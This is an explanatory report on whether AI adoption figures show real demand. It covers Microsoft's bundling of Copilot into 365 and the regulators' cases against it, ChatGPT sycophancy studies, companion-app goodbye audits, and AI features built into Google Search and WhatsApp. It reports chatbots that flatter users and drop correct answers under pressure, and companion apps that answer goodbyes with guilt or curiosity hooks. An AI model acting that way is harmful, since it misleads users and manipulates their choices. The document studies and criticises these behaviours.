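Maddocks published its account in July 2026, and no judgment had been reported by early December. In November the same court rejected one man's consumer-law claims against Microsoft over three emails (Carolino, 2026, *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft*), but that case was unrelated.

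### Investigations in other countries

Microsoft extended the change worldwide in January 2025. According to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* (2026), it gave existing subscribers in Britain Copilot at no extra cost until their subscriptions ran out, then moved them to a more expensive plan unless they switched or cancelled. Stanciuc's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026) reported that a Personal plan with Copilot costs £84.99 a year and the Classic version £59.99.

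On 27 July 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into whether Microsoft gave customers the key facts about the plans, including the difference in cost, before they renewed. According to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA has made no finding and promises an update by the end of the year. The Italian Competition Authority (2026), which had opened a similar investigation in June, suspects that Microsoft also failed to make sufficiently clear that the subscription now included AI.

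The consumer group Consumer NZ complained to New Zealand's regulator about the same practice in January 2025. The regulator wrote to remind Microsoft of its legal obligations but decided not to investigate further (Gelling, 2025, *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator*).

### What a renewal shows about Copilot

Suppose a Personal plan subscriber values the apps at v dollars a year, compared with whatever they would use instead, and Copilot at another c dollars. If they find Copilot a nuisance, c is negative. If they think the only alternative is to cancel, they will renew when v + c is at least 159. If they know about Classic, they will pay for Copilot only if c is also at least 50, the price difference between the plans.

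| Subscriber | Value of the apps (v) | Value of Copilot (c) | Knows of two options | Knows of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes Copilot | A$300 | A$80 | Renews with Copilot | Renews with Copilot |
| Finds it slightly useful | A$300 | A$20 | Renews with Copilot | Switches to Classic |
| Finds it annoying | A$300 | −A$60 | Renews with Copilot | Switches to Classic |
| Barely needs the apps | A$130 | A$0 | Starts to cancel | Switches to Classic |

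The first three subscribers all renew when they know of only two options, though one of them would pay to get rid of Copilot. If the apps are worth A$300 to someone, their renewal shows only that they wouldn't pay more than A$141 a year to get rid of Copilot. Renewing shows that a subscriber prefers the more expensive plan to losing Office, but not whether they prefer having Copilot to not having it.

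Cass-Gottlieb called the apps "essential in many people's lives" and said the bundle has few substitutes. If she is right, many subscribers would have renewed almost regardless of what they thought of Copilot. Renewals would be better evidence of demand for Copilot if the apps were easy to replace. Someone who would pay at most A$120 for the apps alone, but renews at A$159, must value Copilot at A$39 or more.

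Only the last subscriber in the table would discover Classic from the cancellation page, because only they would start to cancel. People who relied on Word and Excel had less reason to look there. Whether subscribers saw the offer therefore depended on how much they needed Office, not on whether they wanted Copilot, so the share who accepted Classic on that page would be weak evidence of what other subscribers would choose.

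We can infer that subscribers preferred renewing to losing Office only if they made a decision. With automatic renewal, someone who never opened Microsoft's emails would have renewed too.

### Why a hidden option is different from a false belief about the product

A Microsoft 365 subscriber, unlike the person who mistook petrol for gin, could be right about the plan they were paying for and still not know that there was a cheaper one. As with the photo service, using the product wouldn't correct this. British subscribers had Copilot at no extra cost until they renewed, so they had time to find out whether they liked it. But if they decided it was useless and hadn't heard of Classic, the only way they knew to avoid paying for it was to give up Word as well.

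Asking subscribers how satisfied they are wouldn't solve the problem either, since they could be happy with the plan and still prefer the same apps for A$50 less. Their choice can only show which plan they prefer if they know about both. A hidden option is therefore easier to fix than a feature nobody can remove, because the company only has to tell people about it.

A win for Microsoft in court wouldn't make the renewals better evidence that people wanted Copilot. Even if the judge accepts that Classic was a retention offer Microsoft had no duty to advertise, most subscribers who never tried to cancel may have renewed without knowing Classic existed.

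Some subscribers did know about the cheaper Classic plan. Information Age's *Microsoft 365 price hikes misled Australians, ACCC says* reports that users told one another to start cancelling to get the Classic offer, and others may have read Microsoft's posts in January 2025. If they kept the Copilot plan anyway, that is much better evidence that they thought it was worth the extra money. But nobody has published an estimate of how many people knew, and a count of renewals doesn't separate them from subscribers who didn't. For those who didn't know, a renewal has a likelihood ratio close to 1, as it does for the photo company's deceived customers.

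The omission would matter little if nearly everyone would have chosen Copilot anyway. This is possible, since Microsoft says it added AI in response to demand. But Microsoft also describes Classic as a retention offer, which gives some reason for doubt. Companies usually limit such offers to customers who are leaving, because many of those who are staying would take them too. Microsoft may also have had other reasons to limit the offer, such as not wanting to maintain an old version for millions of people.

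### What switching after disclosure would show

Microsoft's emails of November 2025 gave subscribers something close to the choice an observer needs to infer their preferences, because they described both plans and gave both prices. But there seems to be no public figure for how many people switched. At the time of the offer, iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* noted that nobody knew how many would accept, and mentioned a possible cost to Microsoft of up to A$175 million. That is about A$65 for each of the 2.7 million subscribers, more than the annual price difference on either plan, so it is a worst case rather than a forecast.

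Even if Microsoft published the number, it would not by itself show how many subscribers wanted Copilot, because people who ignored the email stayed on the Copilot plan too. Suppose 20% of subscribers switched and 40% never read the email. Four in five would appear to have chosen Copilot, even though a third of those who read about both plans had switched.

Some people also tried to switch and couldn't, or didn't trust the offer. In *Received an email about possibly changing account from 'Microsoft 365 Personal'*, a post on Microsoft's help forum, Adrian (2025) asked whether the email was a scam, because the account settings showed no Classic plan. Another subscriber, Bruce D (2025), posted *I received an e-mail offering 365 Family Classic option but cannot switch*. According to the newsletter Office Watch (2025), Microsoft confirmed that some links in its emails weren't working properly.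 These obstacles would make Copilot look more popular than it was.

The refund would have the opposite effect. Someone who had paid A$16 a month for a year, instead of A$11, would get A$60 back by switching. If Copilot was worth A$7 a month to them, they would normally pay the extra A$5 for it and be A$2 a month better off. But they would have to keep Copilot for 30 months to gain as much as the refund would give them, so they might well switch.

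The plans also differed in other ways besides Copilot. Microsoft warned that Classic might not receive new features, so some people may have kept the more expensive plan to get them. The ACCC suggests that subscribers might have chosen Classic to save money, because they didn't want AI, or both. Switching shows that someone didn't think Copilot and the new features were worth the extra price, but they might have been glad to have them for free.

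Microsoft could get a clearer answer at the next renewal by asking subscribers to choose between the two plans, with neither preselected, and paying any refund regardless of their choice. If it also randomly varied the price difference, it could estimate how many people value Copilot at more than A$10, A$50 or A$100 a year. This would resemble the Stanford survey of how much money people would accept to give up AI, but with real money and for a single product.

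### How renewals become AI users

Adding AI to existing subscriptions is becoming a common way to sell it. Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung, in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Microsoft Corporation & Anor*, describe Copilot's inclusion in Microsoft 365 as part of a wider industry trend. Bundling makes it easy to count people as AI customers when they never decided to buy AI.

Anyone who renewed on the more expensive plan, which includes Copilot, would count as having access to AI and as paying for it, even if they had never opened Copilot. According to Maddocks, subscribers have been able to turn Copilot off since January 2025, but doing so doesn't move them to the cheaper plan. If all 2.7 million subscribers renewed for a year, the price rises would bring in between A$108 million and A$135 million, depending on the mix of plans. An analyst could record all of that as consumer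 spending on AI, although some subscribers were only paying to keep Word.

Counts of active users are better evidence because people have to use something to be counted. Two days after the ACCC sued, Microsoft told investors that 900 million people a month used "our AI features across our products", and that 150 million used its Copilots. Renewing a subscription shouldn't put anyone in either figure, but the larger one covers AI features in products people may have opened for other reasons. CIO Dive reported that larger figure as about 900 million "monthly active AI users", which sounds as if they all came for the AI.

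Sales figures could help if they separated customers who chose Copilot from those who got it with Office. Directions on Microsoft (2025), which follows the company, noted that on the same call Microsoft gave no sales numbers for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its version for businesses. For home users, the useful numbers would be how many subscribers are on each plan and how many of them knew about both plans when they last renewed.

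## Chatbots that flatter users and companion apps that resist goodbyes

Microsoft affected what subscribers believed about their options through its emails, not through Word or Excel. A chatbot can itself create the belief or feeling that leads someone to keep using it. A person who asks whether their business plan is any good and is told it is brilliant may think more highly of both the plan and the chatbot. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

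### The update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Four days later, the company began withdrawing the update because it flattered users too much.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

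OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and use with other people's. For a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that one candidate, known inside the company as HH, stood out in these tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise users, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released HH anyway.

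Complaints began right away. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The usual reasoning from revealed preference implies that HH was the better product, because testers freely gave it good ratings and came back the next day. An OpenAI spokesperson gave the Times a version of this argument, saying the company looks at whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

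But a rating applies to one reply at a time. Suppose a writer has ten short stories, two of them good, and wants to know which to send to a magazine. A flattering chatbot praises all ten and gets ten thumbs-up. An honest one praises the two good stories, explains what is wrong with the rest, and gets two thumbs-up and eight thumbs-down. A company that trains its model on these ratings will build the flattering chatbot, even though the writer needs the honest one to choose which stories to send.

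Daily use is harder to dismiss as evidence that people want a chatbot, because they come back to the chatbot as a whole and not to a single reply. They might take weeks to notice that it praises everything, or they might never mind. The complaints don't settle which is true, because they came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, and OpenAI withdrew the update before anyone could see whether the rest would tire of it. OpenAI also went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, included among those he called "too sycophant-y and annoying".

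People could favour a flattering chatbot for several reasons, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which one applies. They could mistake flattery for good advice, in which case their choice rests on a false belief, as Leo's renewal did. They could also know that it flatters them and want the comfort. Or using it could change what they want, so that they come to prefer something they wouldn't have chosen at the start.

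### Do users mistake flattery for good advice?

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how much chatbots flatter users. They gave 11 models several sets of personal questions and statements, including 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

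They then tested how this affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants each recalled a quarrel from their own life and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified.

On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. The pattern was the same when another 804 people read about someone else's quarrel and imagined themselves in it, but the effect on how right they felt was about twice as large.

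Participants' own descriptions of the chatbots are the best evidence that they were mistaken. Those who had talked to the flattering version called it "objective" and "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as those who had talked to the critical one. But the researchers had fixed both chatbots' verdicts in advance. Participants evidently couldn't tell that the chatbot would have taken the same side whatever they had done, which a person looking for an outside opinion would want to know.

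The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery, though. The critical version had instructions to treat people's behaviour as morally unacceptable, so the ratings may partly reflect people's dislike of being scolded.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of the model GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, two had instructions to flatter (one mildly, one strongly), and one had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on a standard test of knowledge. On other factual questions, where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, the mildly flattering one 44.7% and the strongly flattering one 8.7%.

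Two hundred people then each talked with one of the versions about three political questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, the accurate version scored 3.66 for respect and the strongly flattering one scored 4.47. The accurate version also got the lowest satisfaction ratings. The version without instructions got similar ratings to the strongly flattering one, although it had kept to the right answer under pressure nearly seven times as often.

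Naveed and Fain point out that this doesn't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The participants never saw the accuracy tests, and a conversation about the four-day week gave them little chance to notice a chatbot abandoning a fact. They may also have disliked the accurate version's manner more than its disagreement. But the result does show that approval can be a poor guide to reliability. A company with only these ratings couldn't have told which version gave in to almost any wrong answer, and would have ranked the most reliable version last.

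In an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they wanted from AI. People who say this but rate a flattering chatbot highly may want the truth and wrongly think they are getting it.

Flattery doesn't always measurably harm the user. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote emails and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly across versions. If flattering feedback is just as useful for a task, someone who prefers it is simply choosing the more pleasant tool.

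### People who want comfort

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that users who chose a flattering chatbot mostly did not say they chose it for its advice. This suggests that confusion about the quality of the advice was not the only reason for their choice.

In an experiment reported in May 2026, 500 American adults described a personal problem and discussed it with three chatbots, for three turns each. One chatbot agreed with and supported them, one set out several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned their views. The chatbots had neutral names and appeared in random order. When asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the flattering one, compared with the roughly 33% expected if they had chosen at random.

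People who chose the flattering chatbot were more likely than the others to say their chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said theirs gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, participants rated a flattering chatbot well above a neutral one for understanding and encouragement, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

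This is good evidence that many people want comfort and can distinguish it from advice. It is weaker evidence that they know what kind of comfort they are getting. Participants didn't know that Ibrahim and colleagues had instructed the flattering chatbot to affirm whatever people said. Someone who feels understood because a chatbot agrees with them might feel differently on learning that it would also have agreed with the opposite. And 45.4% of participants chose one of the other two chatbots, so a company that made the most popular style the default would give nearly half of these people a style they liked less.

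Some users notice when a chatbot flatters them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments from the second half of 2025 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Users detected flattery by proposing deliberately bad ideas, rephrasing questions, or comparing ChatGPT's answers with those of Claude or Gemini. Many found the praise irritating and wrote instructions to suppress it. But some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation sought out affirming replies for emotional support. The posts can't show how common either group is, because people who haven't noticed the flattery don't post about it.

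The users who asked for GPT-4o back are the best-known example of people who wanted a warmer chatbot after trying the alternative. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Within hours, people were protesting online under #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts on X from nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter", and added, in stronger language, that a lot of smart people are unpleasant.

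These people had used GPT-4o, often for months, and could compare it with GPT-5. They knew which was more advanced, and many said they preferred the older model's warmth. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days as an option for paying users. By October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by year's end.

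It is harder to say how many people wanted GPT-4o back. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. When OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire the model for good, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But only paying subscribers could choose it, so if about one user in fifteen was paying at the time, the share among those who had the choice was about 1.5%. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. In February, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

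Both sides of this debate can cite GPT-4o. A small group preferred it strongly enough to pay for it and protest twice. Most users switched to newer models, but OpenAI had by then made those models warmer too, and many users had no choice.

### Can a chatbot change what its users want?

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for longer than any other except the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Some of its defenders may have valued it because they had grown used to it. Others had formed something like a friendship with it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who described it as a friend of the heart and cried all morning when it was gone.

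*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protests against GPT-4o's retirement as grief at losing an attachment rather than a rational judgment that the new model was less capable. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model designed to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If that is right, GPT-4o partly caused the protests. But people also become attached to friends, dogs and neighbourhoods by spending time with them, and we don't usually conclude that they don't really want to keep them. To show that a chatbot changes what people want, a researcher has to compare its users with similar people who didn't use it.

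In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked situations in which the user might be doing something unwise, so that uncritical support could do harm.

By the end of the study, people who used the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The difference between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for people who used the neutral chatbot. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people.

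The greater inclination to ask the chatbot doesn't by itself show that people's wants had changed. It appeared early in the study and persisted, as one would expect if people quickly discovered that the chatbot was pleasant to talk to. Someone who tries olives and likes them may likewise have learned about olives without any change in taste.

The drop in satisfaction is better evidence, because the participants' friends and families had presumably not become worse. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of the drop to how people compared with the chatbot as a source of understanding. Participants with the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but with the flattering chatbot the difference was only 0.13. Getting understanding easily from a chatbot seems to have made the understanding participants got from people less satisfying.

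The effect is small, and nobody knows whether it would grow or fade over a year. But it creates a problem for anyone who treats continued use as proof of benefit. A user may turn to the chatbot more because it has made the alternative less appealing, and the extra use would then look like evidence of benefit even if the user was no better off. Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that revealed preferences are not always independent evidence of welfare, partly because an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create.

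### Companion apps that respond to a goodbye with guilt or a hook

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. Many users say goodbye before leaving, as they would to a person, which gives the app a chance to respond.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. On each app, they had GPT-4o play the user 200 times, exchanging four messages with a companion before saying goodbye. They looked for replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there. One companion replied, "I exist solely for you, remember?" and then begged the user not to leave.

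| App | Share of goodbyes that got a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none of these replies, which shows that a companion app doesn't have to resist goodbyes. GPT-4o wrote the user's side and the conversations were short, so the audit can't show how often these replies appear in long-running relationships with real users.

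To find out whether the replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot the researchers had built, and then say goodbye. Participants knew they could leave at that point or stay as long as they wanted. Some got an ordinary farewell, and others got a reply based on those in the apps.

People who got the ordinary farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. When the companion said it had one more thing to say before they left, people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The other tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. These included guilt, complaints that the user was leaving too soon, and a message describing the companion grabbing the user's arm.

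De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they had felt on reading the reply, and enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. If it had, their staying would be decent evidence that they wanted the extra time. Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent in response to all the tactics. Guilt explained none of it, perhaps because people had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier.

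A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the curiosity message again. Among those who had chatted for 15 minutes, it raised average curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment was 57 with the message and 58 without it. The message worked just as well after a five-minute chat.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Some were blunt, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Many were just being polite, and some reassured the companion as they left.

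A company that measured only time spent would see none of this. The curiosity message added 82 seconds, or roughly 9%, to a conversation of about 15 minutes, with no gain in enjoyment. Everyone in that group received the same scripted line, so the companion had nothing particular to tell them. Curiosity may also be a want, and people who stayed to hear the "one more thing" may have heard it, but they stayed because of a false impression. Their choice is therefore poor evidence of what they wanted, like any other choice induced by deception.

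Companies also can't rely on angry customers to warn them about these tactics. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The guilt and arm-grabbing messages raised that rating from 46 out of 100 to 70 or more. The rating was 43 for the curiosity message, which kept people longest. People hardly seemed to mind that message, so a company that dropped only the features users complained about would keep it.

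Time spent can be misleading in more serious cases too, because a long conversation can be a sign that something is wrong. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely or troubled people may use it more. *Characterizing the spiral* (2026), a review of delusions associated with AI, cites evidence that conversations tend to go on longer after a chatbot endorses a user's delusions.

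### May adults choose comfort?

One can accept all this evidence and still think adults should be free to use a flattering chatbot. People call the friend who always takes their side, knowing that another friend would be more honest, and we don't usually say they have made a mistake. Someone lonely at two in the morning may have nobody to call. If they understand what the chatbot is and find it comforting, a researcher who calls their choice bad for them is replacing their values with the researcher's own.

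Many #keep4o users made this argument. One compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. In 2020, when OpenAI debated whether to let Replika use its technology, some employees similarly argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. In the post announcing GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) also promised more choice over ChatGPT's personality, on "the principle of treating adults like adults".

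The argument is good when people know what they are choosing, as some of the Reddit users and GPT-4o's defenders clearly did.

This argument is less convincing for people who think they are getting an impartial opinion, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did. Respect for their autonomy is a reason to tell them the chatbot tends to take their side. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the flattery, just as people lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. Nobody in the experiments described here chose between chatbots labelled "agrees with you" and "tells you what it thinks", so it is unknown how many of the 54.6% would choose the same one again.

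Ibrahim and colleagues instead argue from that figure that letting users choose a chatbot's style probably won't be enough to prevent harm, because so many will choose flattery. That may be true, but it is a claim about what is good for people, and someone who values autonomy could accept it and still want to let users choose.

The comfort can also harm someone else. When a flattering chatbot persuades a person that they were right in a quarrel, the friend who doesn't get an apology had no say in the matter. The user's satisfaction therefore doesn't reflect all of the harm, though this no more justifies banning such chatbots than it would justify banning biased friends.

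None of this justifies companion apps that try to stop people leaving. A user who types that they are going to log off has already chosen to leave, and an app designed to respect that choice would say goodbye.

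## AI features in search and messaging that users cannot remove

Unlike people who open a companion app, many of the people whom companies count as AI users never chose to open an AI product, because the AI appeared inside a product they already used. Google's AI Overviews and Meta AI in WhatsApp are two of the largest examples.

### How the features reached their users

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. These summaries, which its Gemini models write from web pages, appear at or near the top of the search results. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining AI Overviews* that they have over 2 billion monthly users. People search as they always have, without asking for an overview, and Google decides whether to show one.

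Searchers can't turn off Google's AI overviews, though Corbett (2026), in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*, describes two workarounds that avoid much of Google's AI. CNA's *I don't want AI in my online search* (2026), a commentary by an academic, points out that it is technically possible to disable AI answers on the results page. After a ruling by British regulators, Google announced and is testing a setting that lets website owners keep their content out of its AI features, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches*. Searchers can't use this setting and will still see overviews drawn from other sites.

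Some schools have asked for search without AI. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that Google was telling schools they would lose access to its search engine if they banned its AI. *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026), a critical commentary on the report, quotes Google's reply that it was giving schools "more choice, not less". Google also said its AI would guide pupils through problems step by step instead of giving them quick answers. This isn't what the schools asked for, though it may be a better product for them. If the Times report is right, a school that keeps Google Search has shown only that it prefers search with AI to losing Google Search.

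Meta added a button for its chatbot, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025. The next month, WhatsApp told the BBC that the feature was optional, meaning that nobody had to use it, but people couldn't remove the button. In May 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders that Meta AI had a billion monthly users. That figure covered all of Meta's apps, including Facebook and Instagram, so it doesn't show how many people used the chatbot in WhatsApp.

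### Seeing, tapping and asking

A company could count someone as a user of an AI feature because they saw it, tapped on it or asked it a question. These show very different levels of interest and would produce very different totals.

Almost everyone who uses Google sees AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded several hundred Americans' searches and found that about 42% of the searches triggered an overview. If each search had a 42% chance of triggering one, someone who searched ten times in a month would have a 99.6% chance of seeing at least one. So counting everyone who sees an overview as a "user" gives roughly the number of people who use Google Search where the feature is available.

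Counting clicks would give a much smaller number. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which followed a panel of users, found that they very rarely clicked on the sources cited in an overview. But this would undercount the people who benefit, since a summary is meant to be read without clicking on anything.

Asking a question is the best evidence of the three, because it takes a decision. In July 2026 Google's chief executive said that AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chatbot, had passed 1 billion monthly active users, but he didn't define "active" (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). He also said that Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into "one seamless Search experience", which makes it harder to know whether a person set out to use AI Mode or reached it from an overview. The same uncertainty applies to Meta AI, whose monthly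 users could include people who tap the button by accident while looking for a friend's name as well as people who talk to the chatbot every evening.

Companies can choose to report more specific figures. In the same remarks, Pichai said that more than 140 million people "engaged with" Ask YouTube, a feature that answers questions about videos, on YouTube's video pages in June. "Engaged with" is still a little vague, but it suggests that people did something. The figure is far below the number of people who watch YouTube.

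### Why staying tells us so little

Suppose 1,000 people use a search engine that shows everyone AI answers. The company will report 1,000 users of those answers whether 900 people want them or only 100 do. Because everyone is counted either way, the figure is no evidence of how many people want the answers.

Microsoft 365 subscribers who learned about the hidden Classic plan could switch to it, but searchers who learned all the facts about AI Overviews still wouldn't have a version of Google without the feature.

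Google users who can't remove AI Overviews can still try another search engine for free. Most people stay, which is some evidence that few of them find the overviews unbearable. But staying doesn't show that they like the overviews, just as renewing Microsoft 365 doesn't show that a subscriber likes Copilot.

Leaving WhatsApp is much harder, because its value to each person depends on who else uses it. Someone who moves to another messaging app can't bring along their family group or the parents at their child's school unless they all agree to move. A person might value these contacts at 50 dollars a month, and would then stay even if they disliked Meta AI enough to pay 40 dollars a month to remove it. Hardly anyone dislikes the Meta AI button enough to give up these contacts, so about as many people would stay on WhatsApp whatever they thought of the button.

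The Meta AI button in WhatsApp is much easier to ignore than a summary at the top of a search page, so conversations with Meta AI are better evidence that people want the product than views of AI Overviews are. If Meta reported how many people ask its chatbot something in WhatsApp every week, we could reasonably infer that most of them find it useful. We still couldn't infer that they prefer it to ChatGPT, since Meta AI is already in the app they have open. For several months, it was also the only general-purpose assistant that Meta's rules allowed in WhatsApp.

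### What competition authorities have done

Italy's competition authority acted first. It opened a case over suspected abuse of market power after Meta built its chatbot into WhatsApp and placed it more prominently than competing services, according to *Meta*, a June 2026 report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.

In mid-October 2025 Meta barred other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the system businesses use to reach people on WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban while it investigated. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened its own investigation in December. In March 2026 Meta let competitors back in for a fee, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reports. The Commission extended its case to Italy in April, and the Italian authority closed its own in June because it no longer had jurisdiction.

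On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' free access to WhatsApp while the investigation continues. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and that Meta could face fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it doesn't comply. Meta said it would appeal, objecting that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a service that many European businesses pay for.

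The Commission has since published its full decision, which rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored their meaningful access (MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The measures are interim, and the Commission's view that Meta abused a dominant position is still provisional.

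*La Commissione Europea ordina a Meta di ripristinare l'accesso a WhatsApp* (Dell'Omodarme, 2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU competition commissioner, described the aim of the Commission's order to Meta as preserving Europeans' freedom to choose which AI assistant they use on WhatsApp. If the order works, people's choices will become better evidence of which assistant they prefer. But the order doesn't require Meta to let people remove Meta AI, so it won't show how many would rather have no assistant in WhatsApp.

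On 9 December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI without fair payment or a workable way to refuse. There is no comparable case on behalf of people who use Google's search engine.

### What happened when researchers hid the overviews

Agarwal and Sen removed AI Overviews from some people's Google searches, which users cannot do themselves. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific in January 2026 and paid them to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension deleted every AI Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. These participants didn't know it was doing this. Another 396 saw Google as usual.

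People evidently read the overviews when they appeared. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw Google as usual clicked through to an average of 0.38 outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people whose overviews were hidden. So the overviews replaced many website visits, and a count of people who relied on them would be well above zero.

Yet hiding them made no measurable difference to how people rated Google. Both groups gave it about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, and their ratings for the quality of the information and how easy it was to find were just as close. More than 95% of each group either noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one.

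Most people seem to have been about as content to open a website as to read Google's summary. The equal averages could also come from a split between people who missed the overviews and people who were glad to be rid of them, but that seems less likely because both groups would probably have noticed that the overviews were gone.

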